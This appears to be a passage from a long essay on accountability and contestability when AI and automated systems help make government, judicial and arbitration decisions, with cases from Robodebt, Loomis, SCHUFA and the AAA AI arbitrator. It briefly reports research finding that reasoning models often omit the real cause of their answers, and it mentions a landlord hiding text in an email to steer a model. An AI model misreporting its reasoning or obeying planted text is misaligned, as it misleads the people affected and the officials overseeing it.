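The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. According to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*, the commission thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and noted that it couldn't impose a sanction. By then the Public Service Commissioner had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations. The available sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion.

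The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025. On 11 March 2026, it announced that it had found two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. It found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence.

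Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports the NACC's finding that shortcomings in the departments were the reason Morrison did not realise the advice was misleading. Morrison welcomed the finding and said ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That is fair, since no minister can check every legal question himself. But it also means that the person with the most authority over the scheme could answer for it by pointing to his officials.

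Some accountability did follow Robodebt. The government cancelled the debts, the inquiry published a 990-page account, and the public service found breaches by individuals. But much of this came years after people had paid money they didn't owe, and the public paid for the settlement. The Ombudsman had the authority to ask questions in 2017 but received misleading answers, so the duty to explain failed when it could have done the most good. The Royal Commission recommended changing the law so that officials could not escape disciplinary findings by leaving the public service.

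Robodebt is strong evidence that officials can steer automated decisions on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence about language models, because income averaging is a simple rule that anyone with payslips and a calculator can check. Investigators would have had a harder time tracing the same debts to a vaguely worded instruction to a language model.

### A judge accused of leaving a ruling to AI

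In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a litigant tried to hold a judge personally liable for a ruling he believed a machine had made. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, had filed five motions in a Nevada family court. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a heading local rules required. Phillips replied that the heading was there, but not in capital letters. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, he concluded that the judge had left the review to AI and never checked the result.

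This is weak evidence of AI. A simple text search or a clerk who applies the rule strictly can miss a heading because of its capital letters, but a language model would usually recognise it. Phillips also had a poor record as a litigant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) records at least ten federal cases he had brought over state court proceedings, none of them successful.

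The federal court dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even if they act maliciously or exceed their authority. Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought isn't a judicial act. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026) quotes the court's reply. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether judges normally perform it, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether it concerned a case before her, and whether the dispute arose from dealing with her as a judge. Judges clearly do normally issue rulings, and this one concerned Phillips's own case. Phillips also cited no authority for his claim that using AI had put the judge outside her jurisdiction.

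Judicial immunity depends on what kind of act the judge performed, not on how she reached her decision, so it also protects a judge who handed the decision over to an AI. One can reasonably object that immunity exists to let judges use their own judgment without worrying that the loser will sue them, and a judge who used no judgment has nothing of that kind to protect. But if an allegation of AI use were enough to remove immunity, many losing parties would make one, and even careful judges would have to defend their private deliberations in court.

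The court did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, whether judges may delegate rulings to AI, or whether such a ruling would survive an appeal. Berman notes that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that she used AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*, Eugene Volokh, who found the decision, pointed out that litigants can still appeal in the state courts, seek other legal remedies or file a disciplinary complaint. Immunity therefore protects the judge from liability to the litigant, but she is still accountable to higher courts and disciplinary bodies, which would need evidence of what she did.

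Judges may face little accountability for faulty opinions. One federal judge said a faulty opinion was a draft that should never have entered the court's docket, and promised changes in his chambers. The courts' administrative office knows of such incidents only anecdotally and doesn't systematically track them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

### What an official may hand over

When a law gives a power to a particular official, she generally can't pass it to someone else unless the law allows her to. Large governments could not work without exceptions, so a minister's staff decide thousands of claims in his name, and he answers to parliament for them. Letting a machine decide in an official's name departs further from the rule, because a minister can question or discipline his staff but not a program.

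Courts applied the principle to arbitrators long before computers. A legal argument about an arbitrator's alleged use of AI, excerpted in another post by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), cites an 1853 Virginia ruling that an arbitrator can't delegate his authority to an agent. It also cites a federal appeals court decision that cancelled an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could determine whether he had influenced the others. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a chatbot, unlike the impostor, has no vote. But it is just as hard to measure a model's influence on an arbitrator who reads its draft before making up his mind.

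For now, much of the American guidance to judges consists of warnings. The federal courts' interim guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal appeal court quoted a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment". The court was commenting on a trial judge's newspaper interview about using AI in an election case, and it wasn't certain that he had used AI in the case under appeal. Neither text specifies how much AI drafting a judge can accept before she has delegated the decision.

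Some laws allow machines to make decisions. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets computers make them under the control of the department's head, as BTW Media explains, but a debt must still arise under social security law. Robodebt's lawyers could therefore have cited a power to automate decisions, but not a power to calculate debts by averaging income. Permission to have a computer do the calculation does not give officials authority to change the rule it applies.

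Programmers can easily lose that distinction when they turn a statute into code. In a 2008 article, the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems amount to delegations of rulemaking power. The line about registered cars in Lind's agency is one such rule, although no legislature voted for it. Carnat argues in *Automation as Delegation of Power* that generative AI makes Citron's concern more pressing, because one system can do many tasks with less scrutiny of its training data. Carnat also finds that European constitutional principles, such as the right to an effective remedy and the duty to give reasons, are hard to translate into instructions for the people who build and run these systems.

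Delegation can also undermine an officer's discretion. If the law says that she *may* waive a benefit cut in cases of hardship, she normally has to consider whether Lind's case deserves a waiver. A fixed-rule program that never grants one has in effect abolished the power. A language model can respond to the details of Lind's hardship, so the complaint that machines are too rigid is weaker here, though an instruction such as "recommend a waiver only in exceptional cases" can make the model almost as rigid as the program. Even if the model is flexible, the law gave the choice to an officer, and if she signs whatever the model recommends, it is hard to argue that she made it.

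### Would logs make machines more accountable?

Supporters of machine decisions can cite the Robodebt inquiry in their favour. The government produced over 958,000 documents, yet the Royal Commission found so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefs. People forget, mislead and protect one another. If software recorded every step of a decision, an investigator might learn in an afternoon what took that inquiry almost a year to establish.

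For a decision like Lind's, the log would have to contain much more than the final draft.

| What an investigator needs to know | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Which rule the system applied | The instructions in force that day, who wrote and approved each change, and the legal advice they had |
| What the model read | The exact text it received, and a list of documents the software omitted |
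| Whether the decision can be repeated | The model version, its settings and the random seed, with a working copy of the system |
| Whether someone chose among drafts | Every run, including rejected drafts and reworded questions |
| Whether the officer checked the draft | Which documents she opened, for how long, and what she changed |
| What officials expected a change to do | Their test results, savings estimates and targets |

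An investigator could use a log like this, kept out of reach of the people it records, to establish who caused Lind's cut far more reliably than by interviewing 400 officers about their habits. The log could also clear the officer who signed, if it showed that the software had never given her the lease.

Someone still has to review the logs. Reading 200,000 decisions at ten minutes each would take more than 33,000 hours, so an auditor would have to take a sample. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one affected decision. If an official has arranged favours for only 20 people, the chance of including any of them is about 4%. Logs therefore make broad changes much easier to find than favours for a few people, unless the auditor already knows where to look.

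Robodebt also shows a limit of logging that better software wouldn't remove. Even a perfect log of the program, with the averaging rule and every debt that came from it, would not have shown why the need for legislation disappeared from the Cabinet proposal in eleven days, or that an official was misleading the Ombudsman. Investigators learned these things from documents and by questioning people, and Withnell and Wilson had to answer because they were people with jobs and duties.

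This is why the last row of the table and the legal advice in the first row matter so much. Most technical logging would omit both, because they concern what officials knew before anyone changed the software. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that, in ordinary government, officials attach legal advice to new policy proposals and set standards for recording important decisions and discussions.

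Judges have a good reason to resist complete logs of their chatbot use. If a judge tests a doubtful idea on a chatbot and then rejects it, publishing the exchange could embarrass her and discourage her from thinking freely. A court could keep the logs sealed and open them only to an appeal court or disciplinary body with a specific reason to look. With such logs, Phillips's allegation would have been easy to check without a lawsuit against the judge.

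A logged machine decision can thus be more accountable than an unrecorded human one, but only if somebody has to answer for what the log contains. A log might show that a named official shifted the burden of proof in March. If no court, auditor or parliament can make that official explain why, Lind has a record of how she lost her benefit but no way to hold anyone to account for it.

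## Contestability: what a person needs to challenge a machine's decision

Even if a parliament made the official who shifted the burden of proof explain himself, Marta Lind's benefit would still be cut. To get it back, she has to challenge the decision. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. It has at least five requirements. Lind has to know that a machine took part. She needs the reasons for the decision, and access to the documents and instructions the machine was given. Somebody with the power to change the decision has to hear her challenge. She also needs enough money and time to pursue it.

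A failure at any of these points can prevent a successful challenge, even if the others work well. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 4,000 people's claims in a year. Half of them realise they can challenge the refusal, half of those work out what evidence they need, and half of those finish the paperwork before the deadline. If the reviewer then decides four out of five of these cases correctly, 400 people receive their money. If the agency explained its refusals well enough that everyone knew what evidence to send, that number would rise to 800, but 3,200 people would still go without.

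Contestability therefore differs from transparency, which is openness about how a system works, and from explanation, which tells one person why she got her result. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (The right to be judged by a human), lists transparency and contestability as separate safeguards for courts that use AI. An agency could publish its code, instructions and error rates, and Lind could still have nobody to appeal to. A tribunal that heard her case from the beginning and ignored the machine's draft could restore her benefit without anyone explaining the draft, but she would still need to know enough about the refusal to know to bring the lease.

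A person can also feel heard without being able to challenge a decision. *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) reviews psychological research in which people accepted unfavourable decisions more readily if they thought the procedure was fair. They valued the chance to give their side even when it was unlikely to affect the outcome. Peluso Lopes expects AI to make court procedures seem less fair. But the same research suggests that an agency could placate some claimants with a courteous complaints chatbot that has no power to change anything.

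### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes its reasons by continuing the text before them. If the draft begins with "The claim is refused", the model continues with reasons that suit a refusal. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the result, but so can everything else in the file, and no step checks that the reasoning includes whatever had the most influence.

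In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was typically longer, so a reader couldn't have spotted the omission by looking for short explanations. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often, but an agency would have to test that on its own model.

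In Lind's case, the investigator's note might have made the difference to the decision even though the letter discusses only the landlord's email. She would then use her appeal to rebut the landlord. The letter would be a poor guide to what she should correct, but a tribunal could still check whether the reasons in it legally justify the cut, whatever caused the model to write them.

An experiment on the file gives better evidence of the cause. The agency could run the case 200 times with the car registration and 200 times without it. If the model cuts the benefit in 160 of the runs with the registration and 30 of the runs without it, including the registration raises the chance of a cut from 15% to 80%, a difference of 65 points with a standard error of about 4. Lind could understand that result without knowing anything about language models, but only somebody with the model, the instructions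 and her file can run the experiment.

### Loomis: checking the inputs of a secret formula

Courts dealt with secret scores before they dealt with language models. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading police in Wisconsin in 2013. The trial judge sentenced him to six years in prison and said that COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. Northpointe, the company behind the score, treated its formula as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how Northpointe had calculated it.

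In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis relied on earlier cases about secret evidence. In one of them, *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a report that the lawyers never saw, and the US Supreme Court found this unconstitutional. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the COMPAS report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests, so he could check those facts and argue that other information made the score wrong.

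The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use such scores. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can be supervised safely in the community. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, adds that officials must attach warnings when they present a score to a judge. The warnings cover the formula's secrecy, the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and research that raises the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates black offenders as high-risk.

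Checking the inputs protects defendants, since a clerk who typed 12 arrests instead of 2 could add years to a sentence. But it doesn't expose faults in the formula. Loomis could check his arrest count, but he couldn't find out whether the formula gave it too much weight. Similarly, a judge who reads in the warnings that scores may be too high for some defendants doesn't learn whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much.

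The court reasonably countered that the alternative to a score was often a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice. Defendants can't inspect a judge's intuition either, but a judge can at least write down how she used the score. Justice Abrahamson, in a separate opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted trial courts to put a meaningful process of reasoning about the tool on the record. An appeal court could then examine that reasoning even if the formula stayed secret.

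### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

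European law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it calculated credit scores automatically but did not make decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

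The judges' main concern was a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything. She couldn't have got one from the bank either, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling does not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to qualify. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. A score that banks follow in nearly every case qualifies, but one that a bank weighs against a long interview may not. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner published an opinion on its implications for AI, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions.

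By that reasoning, the model's draft could count as the decision in Lind's case if officers sign almost every draft. An agency then couldn't avoid the rules just by having an officer sign. It is plausible but uncertain that the reasoning applies here, because the same agency produces and signs the draft, so Lind at least knows whom to ask. She would also need the agency's figures on how often officers change the drafts.

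### Dun & Bradstreet: what the company must explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good and told her it had given certain personal details equal weight. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide a proper explanation, but the authority responsible for enforcing the order decided that the agency had already given her enough information.

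In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, since she could make little use of either. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. They held that the main purpose of the explanation is to let her give her view and challenge the decision.

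A company can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights. National law can't impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets. Loomis would have been better off under this approach, since a judge could have examined the weights privately. However, the EU law in question doesn't cover criminal investigations and prosecutions.

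The ruling suits a credit score better than a language model, because nobody can fully describe the principles a language model applies. The agency can still disclose a good deal, including its instruction to treat a registered driver as a resident "unless the claimant proves otherwise." That instruction is a principle in the ordinary sense, and Lind can argue strongly that an explanation without it is incomplete. The suggestion about different data also fits the car registration experiment, as long as the agency reports how often the result changed over many runs.

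### The rules in force

Both rulings interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions with significant effects unless a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. The judges in *SCHUFA* said the safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to challenge the decision. Article 22 therefore usually lets a state automate a decision first and involve a human later. It protects Lind much less if an officer really considered her claim, because the decision was then not fully automated.

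The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. Systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case are also high-risk, but purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments, are not. A system can be exempt if it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the outcome, so agencies may be tempted to describe a draft as preparatory work.

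Operators of high-risk systems that help to make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is being used. They must also keep its logs for at least six months, though an appeal can easily take longer. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by such a decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an officer made the decision, as long as she based it on the system's output. But it doesn't entitle Lind to a new decision.

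She may also have to wait, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so it's arguable whether the delay covers it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so Lind can't safely count on it before that date.

The UK has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and organisations may now generally make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The change matters more to businesses than to benefits offices, because British law has let computers make many social security decisions since 1998.

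The British Act treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, which is a better test than whether a person signed it. However, ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. A government that wanted its benefits decisions to count as human could try to define a quick check as meaningful, though Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

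### Lind's appeal

Lind's refusal letter has an officer's signature and one sentence of reasons. The table compares what she has with what she would need.

| Requirement | What Lind has | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter signed by an officer | A statement that a language model drafted the decision |
| Reasons | "The evidence indicates that your brother normally lives with you" | The facts that decided the case, and how the agency reads "normally lives" |
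| Access | Her own copies of what she sent | The text the model received, a list of omitted documents, and the instruction about vehicles |
| A reviewer | An officer who works from the same draft | Someone who can read the lease, reject the instruction and restore the benefit |
| Affordable time | A month to appeal, on the reduced benefit | Free advice, and the old rate of benefit until the review ends |

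The list of omitted documents might be enough to resolve the case. If Lind sees that the model never received her lease, she can send it again, and a junior officer could correct the decision in a week. But if the model did receive the lease and the instruction about vehicles outweighed it, the officer can't help, because officers have to follow that instruction too. Lind then needs a tribunal that can decide what the law requires. Without access, she can't tell which appeal to bring.

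Paying the old benefit rate during an appeal is the most expensive safeguard for the agency, since some people will appeal only to delay a correct cut, and the agency may never recover the money. But without these payments, a claimant who can't pay her rent may accept a wrong decision. A government could limit the cost by deciding appeals quickly, but the need for speed is also what would most easily tempt it to use a machine to decide them.

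### An appeal to the same model

Suppose the agency sends Lind's appeal to the model that drafted the refusal. If the file and the instructions are unchanged, the second decision is another draw from the same distribution. Because a model's answers to hard questions can vary between runs, some refusals will turn into approvals. But if the agency reran every claim this way, it would make about as many errors as before, because chance would reverse about as many correct decisions as wrong ones.

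The errors that matter most would remain on appeal. A model that discounts handwritten letters will discount them again, and an instruction that puts the burden of proof on the claimant will still apply. Showing the model its first decision adds another problem. Suttle and Lillis found that some models then mostly keep to their answer while others give in to most counterarguments, so Lind's chances would depend on which kind the agency had bought.

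The appeal can still be worthwhile if it includes new information. A model that receives the missing lease may well reach the right result within minutes, which is better than waiting eight months for a human hearing. A machine is therefore a reasonable first stage for appeals about missing or mistaken documents. If the complaint is about the model or its instructions, a second model from another developer would help only partly. It may have been trained on much of the same text, and it will apply the same burden of proof if the agency gives it the same instructions. A human reviewer who must follow those instructions will also apply that burden of proof.

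### When only thousands of cases reveal the steering

After the official's one-line edit to the instructions, the agency refuses 90,000 claims a year instead of 80,000. Each person refused has about a one in nine chance of being among the 10,000 who would have won under the old wording. If a court asks each claimant to prove that the edit probably caused her refusal, and the refusal is her only evidence, every claimant will fail, including the 10,000 whom the edit harmed.

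Claimants could pool their letters through a welfare charity. The charity would need about 1,500 decisions from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point fall in the approval rate at the usual level of statistical significance. Few charities see that many. A charity's clients also aren't a random sample, so the agency could answer that the charity had received weaker claims.

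Winning individual cases may not expose a flawed rule. During Robodebt, Australian tribunal members ruled in some appeals that averaging could not establish a debt. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where it might have lost publicly, and kept using averaging on other people. For the department, paying the few who appealed was much cheaper than correcting the rule.

A right to contest must therefore cover the rule as well as the result. Lind, or an organisation acting for her, would need to be able to ask a court to make the agency disclose its changes to the instructions and rerun a sample of old claims under both versions. European law helps in part. In *SCHUFA*, the judges described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies without an individual invoking it, so a regulator need not wait for a claimant who can prove her own case.

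### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated machine

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the law should focus on the system and give up on a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce and that would include due process, privacy and equality. He has in mind decisions, including those on welfare, that agencies make in large numbers and have enough past data for. He would not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments.

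One of Huq's examples resembles Lind's. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and a conscientious employee investigated and found the mistake. Most people would want everyone to have access to such an employee, but Huq considers the effect across all cases. Human reviewers would also reverse correct decisions, and the people who appeal would often be those with money and education rather than those the machine had wronged. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who object to their children's correct low grades and persuade a human reviewer to raise them.

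Appeals can add more errors than they correct, as he fears. Suppose the agency refuses 80,000 claims, 4,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 400 appeal, and of the 76,000 correctly refused, 3,800 appeal. Officers allow 70% of the good appeals and 10% of the bad ones. They correct 280 errors and make 380 new ones, leaving 100 more wrong decisions than before. If they allowed only 5% of the bad appeals, they would make 190 new errors, and the total would fall by 90. An engineer who discovered that the search program drops the ninth attachment might prevent 1,000 wrong refusals, mostly of people who would never have appealed.

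Huq also notes that differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after judges gained more freedom to depart from the American federal sentencing guidelines in 2005. This is weaker support than the arithmetic, because those judges were choosing sentences rather than correcting a machine's mistakes. Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and the human decision-makers who replaced it found far fewer of them.

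Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that people's flaws do not justify handing decisions to machines. They say that automated systems rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision, and that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms may never be able to handle. But they agree with Huq that people often review algorithms' output badly.

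Counting both kinds of error equally also favours Huq. Lind can lose her home through a wrong refusal, while a wrong payment loses the agency some money. If a wrong refusal is twice as bad as a wrong payment, the appeals in the example do more good than harm, because the 280 corrected refusals count as 560, against 380 new wrong payments. Huq replies that money paid by mistake could have gone to someone in need, but that is true only if the agency would have spent it on benefits.

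A system can also be right on average and unfair to someone unusual. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that anyone who applies such a rule should consider how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction about her is, and how much harm a mistake would do. In the statistical sense, a score is calibrated if 80% of the claims it rates at 0.8 are wrong. It could meet that standard and still give the agency no information about the other 20%, which may include Lind's. Huq means more than this by calibration, but even a system that met his standard would make mistakes, and Lind knows things about her brother that no data set contains. Since a language model can read her reply, she could be allowed to correct the file without having a right to a human decision.

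Steering is a harder problem for Huq's proposal. To find out whether a system is well calibrated, somebody has to decide which of its past decisions were correct. If the agency judges them by its new instruction, refusing a claimant who failed to prove where her brother sleeps counts as correct, and the system will score well because of the edit. The right Huq proposes would protect Lind better than an officer's glance at a draft, but only if a court or another body independent of the agency set the standard for the test.

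## Arrangements that limit steering

Each arrangement for limiting steering restrains only some of the people who could steer a decision. An independent standard for testing the system would stop Lind's agency from evaluating its own decisions, but it would not stop a landlord from hiding a sentence in his email or an officer from rerunning the model until she likes the draft. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that provides private dispute resolution, combines several of these arrangements in its AI arbitrator and publishes the rules.

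### The AI arbitrator's procedure

The American Arbitration Association launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and has since added commercial disputes of the same kind. Each case has two parties, who must both agree to use the system. According to the Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, it handles only claims for money and can't yet be used for binding arbitration in California. The Association reports training it on more than 1,500 past construction awards, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). Its performance in commercial cases therefore needs separate evidence.

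Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant pays $2,500, which covers the Association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to accept. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for that. If it accepts, the claimant files its argument, evidence and legal sources, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies, with ten business days for each round.

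The software summarises what each side has filed, and the parties check and comment on the summaries. It then identifies the key issues, which a human arbitrator can edit. After analysing the issues, the software drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before she signs it. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, she can correct clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but can't reconsider who should have won.

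According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award. A builder could correct a wrong delivery date in the summary, but if the model treated the late delivery as decisive when the contract allowed for it, he would find out only from the final award.

The same page says that a human always decides the case. Under the more exact wording of the rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision" that the human reviews and finalises. In the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, Diana Didia, the Association's chief information and innovation officer, says openly that the system, unlike tools that only summarise documents, proposes outcomes and intentionally influences the arbitrator. She defends this by arguing that people get tired, biased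 and short of time, while software reads every line.

### What the early figures measure

The Association puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. The National Law Review traces these figures to early testing. *International Arbitration*, a note by the law firm Akin Gump, projects a larger time saving, with a typical low-value case taking 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75.

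The deadlines in the rules make that projection look optimistic. Once the respondent has agreed, the three rounds of filing can take 30 business days, or six weeks, and the award can take another week. A case that uses all the time allowed lasts at least 49 days, not counting the time for comments. To finish in 30 days, the parties have to file early. The human arbitrator's part normally takes no more than a week, so removing her would save money but not much time.

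These figures don't include how often arbitrators changed the draft, or how often an arbitrator working without one would have reached a different result. An outsider needs both to judge whether the human review is real. The fee gives some reason for concern. If $1,500 of it went to an arbitrator who normally charges $400 an hour, it would cover less than four hours of her time for the whole case.

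### Whom the Association's rules restrain

The rules restrain the parties fairly well. The software and the arbitrator may consider only what is in the parties' submissions, so a private email to the arbitrator shouldn't count. One possible gap is that the rules don't provide for a party to answer the other side's comments on the summaries. A party can also rehearse its case alone on the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator. Either side can buy access, but the rules don't require a party to disclose that it has done so.

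The Association is much less restrained as the operator. It publishes and dates its rules, and the version in force when a case is filed governs that case. This matters because the Association amended the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) within four months. Old versions stay available, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees*. But these rules cover procedure, and the model's instructions are a separate text. The Association or the human arbitrator may "direct the AI as needed", and the rules don't require them to disclose those directions to the parties.

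The July release notes disclose faults in the software. The Association had fixed one that let the software determine an award before it had finished analysing the issues. Another, still unresolved, could make a page of case highlights wrongly indicate that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who trusted that page might think the claimant had nothing to argue. The notes don't name the model version or list any changes to the instructions, so a lawyer couldn't use them to find out whether the system that handled her client's case was the same as the previous month's.

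Didia thinks a system needs to be validated again whenever its underlying model changes, and notes that many organisations don't know which models their tools run on. The Association monitors its system's performance continuously and sends problems to its own staff. This monitoring should catch many errors, but it can't restrain the Association itself.

The software also picks the human arbitrator from the Association's roster, and the rules don't explain how. If a party objects to the arbitrator for bias or a lack of independence, the software picks another. An arbitrator might rewrite fewer drafts if she suspected that rewriting them led to fewer appointments. There is no evidence that this happens, and the Association could remove the doubt by publishing the selection method or drawing names at random.

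The arbitrator can also steer the decision. According to the release notes, she can edit an issue and regenerate the analysis. This lets her reword the question, and the parties won't see the earlier version. The software now requires her to give feedback on the key issues before she turns to the amounts, but it can't ensure that she reads the evidence.

A losing party who suspects that the arbitrator signed the award without reading it has few ways to find out. Parties who use the Association's rules agree not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff as witnesses, and neither the arbitrator nor the staff can be held liable. Arbitrators traditionally have similar protection, for the same reason that judges do. The parties can also get copies only of documents that the Association doesn't consider privileged or confidential. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*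 reports an apparently new kind of decision in Canada, which set aside an arbitral award for relying too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no invented citations or other glaring mistakes.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, gives the human a smaller role. In August it launched a platform for small disputes on which the AI makes findings and decides the case. A human arbitrator confirms that the reasoning is sound before the award goes out. This check is weak in close cases, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert found sound reasoning in pairs of answers that reached opposite results.

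### Consent and small sums

When two companies are offered the AI arbitrator after a dispute has begun, they can compare it with the ordinary procedure and refuse it, so the Association has a reason to keep both sides' trust. Lind, however, can't take her housing claim to another state's benefits agency, so her consent would mean little unless she could choose a human officer without waiting longer or losing money.

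Limiting machine decisions to small disputes caps the harm that one bad decision can do and gives a party less reason to spend money on steering it. The cap doesn't restrain an operator who gains a little from each of thousands of cases. If 10,000 claimants each lose $1,200 a year, the agency keeps $12 million a year, though no single case looks important. A sum that is small for the agency can also matter a lot to a claimant, who may need it for rent.

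The Association's rules set no upper limit on the amount in dispute, but the fee makes the procedure unattractive for very small claims. A claimant who is owed $5,000 must pay half that amount to file, although the award may require the other side to cover the fee.

### Choosing the model in the contract

The parties to an AI arbitration choose the procedure, but the Association chooses the model. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) suggests that companies could choose the model themselves, though for a narrower use than judging a whole case. When a contract doesn't cover something that later happens, a court sometimes has to supply the missing term, and a model's prediction of what the parties would have written could be evidence.

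To test such predictions, Arbel and Hoffman removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to identify it. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right about 60% of the time when it was unusual.

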